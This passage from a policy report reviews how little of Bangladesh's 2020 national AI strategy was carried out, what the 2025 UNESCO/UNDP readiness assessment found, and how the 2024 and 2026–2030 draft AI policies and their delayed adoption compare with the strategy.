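Larger computing facilities and a dedicated AI fund were still proposals when the government drafted a policy to replace the strategy. The Daily Star's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* reports plans to buy GPUs for shared use at the National Data Center and to create a fund of 2 to 2.5 billion taka (roughly $16–20 million) up to 2030. The proposed fund suggests that the AI start-up fund planned for 2021–22 either never opened or fell short.

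The privacy law, due in 2020–21, is a clearer failure. Honda and colleagues found that the government was still consulting the public on a draft Personal Data Protection Ordinance in May 2025, a few weeks before the strategy's last planning year ended.

Jahangir, in *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?*, points to repeated leaks of personal data from identity, health and education systems, and argues that no institution meaningfully changed its processes afterwards. The draft ordinance included rules on reporting such breaches. An earlier law would not have stopped every leak, but it could have given people a right to know when the state had lost their data.

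### The readiness assessment of November 2025

These separate findings match those of the most comprehensive official study of AI in the country, a readiness assessment that the ICT Division, a2i, UNESCO and UNDP began in 2024 and presented in Dhaka on 20 November 2025. The assessment used a standard method that UNESCO developed to support its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. All 193 member states approved the recommendation in 2021, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

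UNESCO's method covers five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. It relies on a long questionnaire in which UNESCO asks, for example, whether the government has chosen priority sectors for AI and whether it tells people when AI systems profile them. In Bangladesh, the assessors combined national data with consultations in the public and private sectors (BSS, *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled*, 2025).

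A readiness assessment measures a country's condition, which may change for reasons unrelated to any plan, so it is not an audit of a strategy. This assessment's independence was also limited because two of its four partners, the ICT Division and a2i, were responsible for much of the work under review.

The assessors' conclusions about the strategy itself are known only in outline. Honda and colleagues, who used a draft from April 2025, report that the assessors found the strategy consistent with UNESCO's recommendation. The strategy is 20 months older than the recommendation, so the two can share only general principles, such as fairness and transparency. The finding does not indicate whether anyone carried out the plan.

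According to Wasif, the assessors named 15 priority actions and found fragmented data, a shortage of GPUs, outdated curricula and "nearly absent" teaching on AI ethics. BSS also reports unreliable power and internet outside Dhaka, and too few specialists in AI, cybersecurity and data protection. Adhikari and colleagues cite figures from the assessment showing that 66.8 per cent of people in towns and cities used the internet, against 29.7 per cent in rural areas. Most farmers would therefore struggle to use the strategy's proposed advice services unless these also worked by telephone.

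The diagnosis had barely changed in six years. In its 2019 draft, the ICT Division had already named access to data and the shortage of talent as the two major problems. Jahangir, an assistant professor at North South University in Dhaka, reads the new assessment as showing that ministries still keep data to themselves and lack common standards, which the strategy had scheduled for 2022–23. He also notes that Bangla lacks the large open datasets developers need to make AI work well for most Bangladeshis.

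Accounts of the assessment differ on public trust. BSS, the state news agency, reports high confidence in government digital services, while Jahangir sees signs of falling trust. Both could be right if confidence started high and then fell. In October 2025 the World Bank, a more independent source, described the country's preparedness for AI as low and warned that this left young workers vulnerable, as The Daily Star's *Bangladesh's low AI readiness puts young workforce at risk* (2025) reports.

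The assessment has led to at least one follow-up. In June 2026, UNESCO and the government held a three-day course on AI ethics and governance for senior officials and procurement staff, according to Bangla Outlook's *Bangladesh strengthens civil service capacity for ethical AI governance* (2026). The course was much shorter than those the strategy suggested for government staff.

### Why so little came of the plan

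Wasif wrote in January 2026 that "almost none" of the strategy's roadmaps materialised. The available evidence supports him, although he does not go through the roadmaps one by one. A missing public record is also weaker evidence than a confirmed failure, because the ICT Division may have written some of the internal strategies and guidelines without publishing them.

Officials described more progress, but mostly in digital governance rather than on the strategy itself. At the launch of the readiness assessment, BSS reported a "strong foundation in digital governance", which is largely an achievement of Digital Bangladesh. The head of the ICT Division, Shish Haider Chowdhury, said the assessment would help finalise the new AI policy. Neither account includes a claim that the government had completed the 2020 strategy.

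The dates support Wasif's view that the lack of binding institutional commitments mattered more than political disruption. Hasina's government fell in August 2024, after four of the five yearly stages had ended. One party had held power throughout those four years, yet there was no task force and the privacy law was unfinished. The upheaval can explain why Noipunno stalled and why little happened in the final year, but not the failures of 2021 and 2022.

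The pandemic probably slowed early work on the strategy by drawing staff and money away from AI. Bangladesh confirmed its first Covid-19 cases in March 2020, the month on the strategy's title page, and a list of policies from the Bangladesh Computer Council (2023) includes a separate national ICT roadmap for the period after Covid-19. But there is no direct evidence of which tasks it delayed, and officials could have written data standards from home. The pandemic could plausibly explain a delay of one or two years, but the privacy law was still a draft almost four years after its deadline.

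A lack of money is a stronger explanation. Honda and colleagues found no information on government financing for AI, and education as a whole received less than 2 per cent of GDP. Their interviewees called the cost of computing equipment a particular obstacle and saw the government as the main body able to pay for it. The projects that went ahead, or now look likely to, usually had funding and a responsible agency. For example, South Korea is paying for the AI hub, and UNDP supports a2i.

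This is consistent with Wasif's explanation, because a budget is one of the most practical ways to bind an institution. If the finance ministry had set aside money for the research centre, someone would have had to spend it or explain why they had not. But a lack of money does not explain every delay. A task force, a privacy law and common data standards are cheap compared with a data centre, and the first two did not arrive on time either. All three needed ministers to treat them as urgent and other ministries to cooperate, and the strategy gave the ICT Division no power to compel either.

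Binding commitments would not have been enough on their own. A legal deadline for a research centre would not have provided the researchers to staff it, and the readiness assessment found shortages of the specialists needed to enforce a privacy law. The government's priorities also mattered. Hasina's government vigorously used the Digital Security Act, under which, as Wasif notes, the authorities arrested journalists and silenced opponents. The state could act on digital matters when its leaders wanted it to, but a law limiting what officials could do with personal data seems to have been less urgent for them.

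## The draft policies that replaced the strategy, 2024 to 2026

The ICT Division published a draft National AI Policy in 2024, about a year before the strategy was due to end. By then Hasina's government had replaced Digital Bangladesh with a programme called Smart Bangladesh. This was tied to Vision 2041, the government's plan to make Bangladesh a developed country by that year.

### The 2024 draft

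The 2024 draft kept most of the strategy's aims. According to The Daily Star's *Govt drafts AI policy to tap its potential, tackle concerns*, they included faster growth, easier access to public services, AI in education, public and private research funding, and ethical rules that protect human rights.

The 2024 draft mainly changed who would run the work. The strategy had no body to coordinate its ministries. The draft proposed an independent National Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence to coordinate AI projects, track them with performance indicators and study their social, economic and environmental effects. Regular indicators would have been an improvement on the strategy. The March 2020 text had also planned a "centre of excellence", but only as one of several research institutions. Under the 2024 draft, a high-level advisory council would guide the work in each sector.

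The draft left much of the legal detail to a National Strategy for AI, which the government would write and then update every two years. This is odd, because Bangladesh already had a document of that name. The Daily Star's report does not mention the 2020 strategy, and the drafters may have meant a new edition of it. Either way, the draft no longer relied on the March 2020 text. The two-year cycle would have fixed a fault in the 2020 strategy, which has no known revised edition even though ChatGPT came out halfway through its timetable.

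Postponing the legal detail left gaps in the draft. Amio Galib Chowdhury, a graduate student at Texas State University, complained in the Daily Star article *National AI Policy must address vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* that the draft called for preventing bias but gave no specific guidance on making training data diverse. A diagnostic system trained on data from patients abroad, for example, may work badly for Bangladeshis.

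In July 2024, student protests over reserved government jobs grew into a national uprising, and Hasina resigned and fled the country on 5 August. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus then governed until an election in February 2026. The ICT Division never finalised the 2024 draft.

### The interim government's draft for 2026–2030

The interim government began with a broader plan, a 171-page draft strategy for digital transformation that the ICT Division published in February 2025. It drew partly on UNESCO's method for assessing AI readiness. DigiBangla Tech's *ICT Division Unveils Draft of National Digital Transformation Strategy and Roadmap* (2025) reports a target of 7 to 8 million people with IT skills by 2030. The draft also included training to help the garment industry adapt to AI, a subject missing from the 2020 strategy.

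A separate AI policy followed. In November 2025 Taiyeb announced rules for using AI in government offices, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Bangladesh Drafts New AI Policy to Guide Government Use* (2025). On 28 January 2026 the ICT Division opened the draft National AI Policy 2026–2030, which covers the whole economy, for public comment. The strategy's drafters are not known, but SOAS, a college of the University of London, names Nazam Laila as a co-drafter and editor of the new policy. Laila wrote a doctoral thesis at SOAS on digital power in Bangladesh's platform economy.

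The 2026 draft sorts AI systems into four groups by the harm they could do, an approach Wasif traces to the European Union's AI Act. It bans the first group, which includes mass surveillance and social scoring (an authority rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result). Wasif also lists AI-enabled weapons among the banned uses, and The Daily Star lists deepfakes intended to disrupt elections. The 2020 strategy did not ban any use of AI.

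High-risk systems, such as those used in health care, policing, hiring and credit, would need an "algorithmic impact assessment". For such an assessment, a bank that wants software to decide on farmers' loans would typically have to work out who might be wrongly refused, test whether the software treats some groups worse than others, and plan how to correct mistakes. The draft also provides for explanations of automated decisions, ways to challenge them, and human review. The strategy had promised only a guideline on explanations.

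The bank would also be strictly liable, meaning that it would have to answer for harm even if it had not intended any. This would settle who is responsible when AI causes harm, which the strategy had left open. But the rule could discourage useful systems as well as dangerous ones. A hospital, for example, might avoid a good diagnostic tool for fear of being sued. Md Ashraful Goni of Stony Brook University in New York praised the draft's emphasis on rights but warned in The Daily Star that assessments and central oversight could burden young companies. A proposed "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could experiment safely, might help some of them.

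The draft discusses the threat to jobs more openly than the strategy does. It estimates that automation may threaten up to 60.8 per cent of garment jobs, or about 2.7 million, and 5.38 million low-skilled jobs across all sectors by 2041. The measures in the 2026 draft are weak for a problem of this size. Teaching AI from grades 8 and 9 will not help a sewing-machine operator who left school years ago, so most of the help would have to come from retraining programmes.

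The draft's main projects also include a national large language model in Bangla. Wasif names Hishab as the only company currently making such models and objects that the draft offers no pathway to Bangla-language AI. The objection is fair, given how small the public GPU cloud is.

### Which earlier policy the ICT Division was criticising

According to DigiBangla Tech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026), the ICT Division's press release of 28 January called the earlier AI policy under the Awami League "largely service-oriented" and closely linked to the political agenda of Smart Bangladesh. The Division said the new draft put the foundations first.

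The earlier policy mentioned in the release is almost certainly the 2024 draft, although the release does not name it. The 2020 document was titled a strategy, not a policy, and presented AI as the next stage of Digital Bangladesh, not Smart Bangladesh. Taiyeb also compared the new policy with a draft from a year and a half earlier, which fits 2024.

Taiyeb gave The Daily Star nearly the opposite comparison to the one in the press release, saying that the earlier draft had focused mainly on infrastructure and that the new one dealt with practical problems of service delivery. Neither description helps much in understanding what changed, because the 2024 draft covered services, skills, research and ethics. The new draft also did not break completely with Smart Bangladesh, since The Daily Star reports that it is still aligned with Vision 2041.

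### The strategy and the 2026 draft compared

| | March 2020 strategy | 2026–2030 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Seven, each with a list of proposed uses | Rules for all sectors; priorities include public services, agriculture, health and disaster response |
| Coordinating body | None; a task force with undefined powers | A National Data Governance and Innovation Agency, with ministries overseeing their own sectors |
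| Law and ethics | A privacy law and guidelines to be written later; no independent oversight | Banned uses, impact assessments, strict liability and an oversight committee |
| Money | No budget | An innovation fund of 2 to 2.5 billion taka up to 2030 |

Agriculture, health and public services remain priorities in the 2026 draft. Neither the press release nor The Daily Star lists transport or manufacturing among them, although the draft's rules would still apply to both sectors. The draft's proposed uses in farming resemble those in the strategy six years earlier, and include pest detection and local weather forecasts for 16 million farming households.

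The draft's biggest change is to propose an act of parliament creating an Independent Oversight Committee to audit systems for bias, instead of leaving oversight to the ICT Division. The committee could only recommend suspending a harmful system, so its influence would depend on whether ministries followed its recommendations.

The draft could also build on laws that did not exist in 2020. The interim government issued a data protection ordinance in 2025. Its elected successor had ratified the Personal Data Protection Act by August 2026, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Bangladesh, whose account appears in BSS's *Rehan Asif Asad outlines govt's five priorities for ICT, telecom* (2026). The privacy law that the strategy had scheduled for 2020–21 therefore arrived about five years late.

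The innovation fund is small, at about $3–4 million a year over five years. South Korea is paying roughly the same amount each year for a single AI hub in Dhaka. But officials can put even a modest figure in a budget. The draft also includes tax and customs relief on servers and other hardware for start-ups and universities.

### The agency that did not exist

Wasif considers the draft a serious attempt at governance but thinks its institutions are its main weakness. The National Data Governance and Innovation Agency, which was supposed to coordinate the policy, did not yet exist as a working body in January 2026. The draft refers to the agency throughout but gives no opening date or estimate of the capacity it would need. Nobody had drafted the act for the oversight committee either. Wasif therefore thinks the policy could fail as the 2020 strategy did.

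The strategy's task force had much the same problem. The 2026 draft has some safeguards that the strategy lacked, including annual reports, a compulsory review in 2028 and an expiry date of 2030, when a permanent AI act is supposed to take over. These would make a failure easier to see, but the annual reports would not be written if the agency responsible for them did not exist.

Later evidence supports Wasif. In August 2026, members of the American chamber were still asking the government to form a "National Data Governance Authority" soon, probably the same body under a slightly different name. In July, experts quoted in Naya Diganta's *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি* said that Bangladesh badly lacked the institutions and trained staff to carry out an AI policy.

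### Promised for February, unfinished in December

Officials missed a series of deadlines. In December 2025 the ICT Division's secretary, Shish Haider Chowdhury, admitted that the policy might not be ready by the new year, as first planned, but promised that "you will definitely get it" before the election (DigiBangla Tech, *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election*, 2025). The draft came out for comment only 15 days before the vote on 12 February, which left little time to consider the responses. On 4 February the secretary told a meeting in Kuwait that the policy would "hopefully" be in place that month (Hossain, *Bangladesh pledges maiden AI policy at DCO General Assembly in Kuwait*, 2026).

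The government formed after the election, led by Tarique Rahman of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, has given conflicting accounts of its progress on a national AI policy. In July the minister for telecommunications and IT, Fakir Mahbub Anam, told a conference in Shanghai that Bangladesh was "progressing rapidly" with the policy. BSS's *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026) also reports that the government was drafting guidelines for AI in the public sector and establishing AI centres of excellence in several regions, whereas the 2024 draft had proposed a single national centre. Three weeks after the conference, according to BSS, Rehan Asif Asad, the prime minister's adviser on telecommunications and IT, said that a joint team from government, business and universities would begin work on the policy in the fourth quarter.

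The minister may have been counting the interim government's draft as progress, while the adviser was describing a fresh start. The adviser's version seems more reliable because it gave a date and a procedure and was less flattering to the government. Naya Diganta's *এআইয়ের অপব্যবহার যাতে না হয় সেদিকে খেয়াল রাখতে হবে* reports that around the start of September the law minister also acknowledged that Bangladesh had not yet proposed a scheme for regulating AI.

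On 5 November, while opening a business summit in Dhaka, President Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir said that the government had begun work on a "values-centred" policy emphasising ethics, human rights and risk-based regulation (Manab Zamin, *দেশকে এআই প্রয়োগ ও উদ্ভাবনের সক্ষমে পরিণত করতে হবে*, 2026). The emphasis on risk suggests that the January draft's main idea has survived the change of government, though not necessarily its bans or its rule on liability.

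Some outsiders still treat the January text as the basis for the final policy. In *Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh*, Policzer, Mohamed and Moriarity (2026) recommend adding audits of government AI tools before and after launch, and a purchasing rule requiring the tools to work in Bangla, regional dialects and minority languages. They wrote the report as McGill University students in response to a question from BacharLorai, a non-profit that Wasif co-owns, so their interest in the draft is not independent of his.

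The drafts have replaced the 2020 strategy as the focus of official work, but by early December 2026 there was no report that the government had adopted any version of the policy. There is also no record that it formally withdrew the strategy, whose timetable ended in mid-2025. No act or known cabinet decision backed the strategy, so a government could let it lapse without repealing anything. In Kuwait, the ICT secretary still cited it as a sign of progress, saying that Bangladesh had already prepared an AI strategy.
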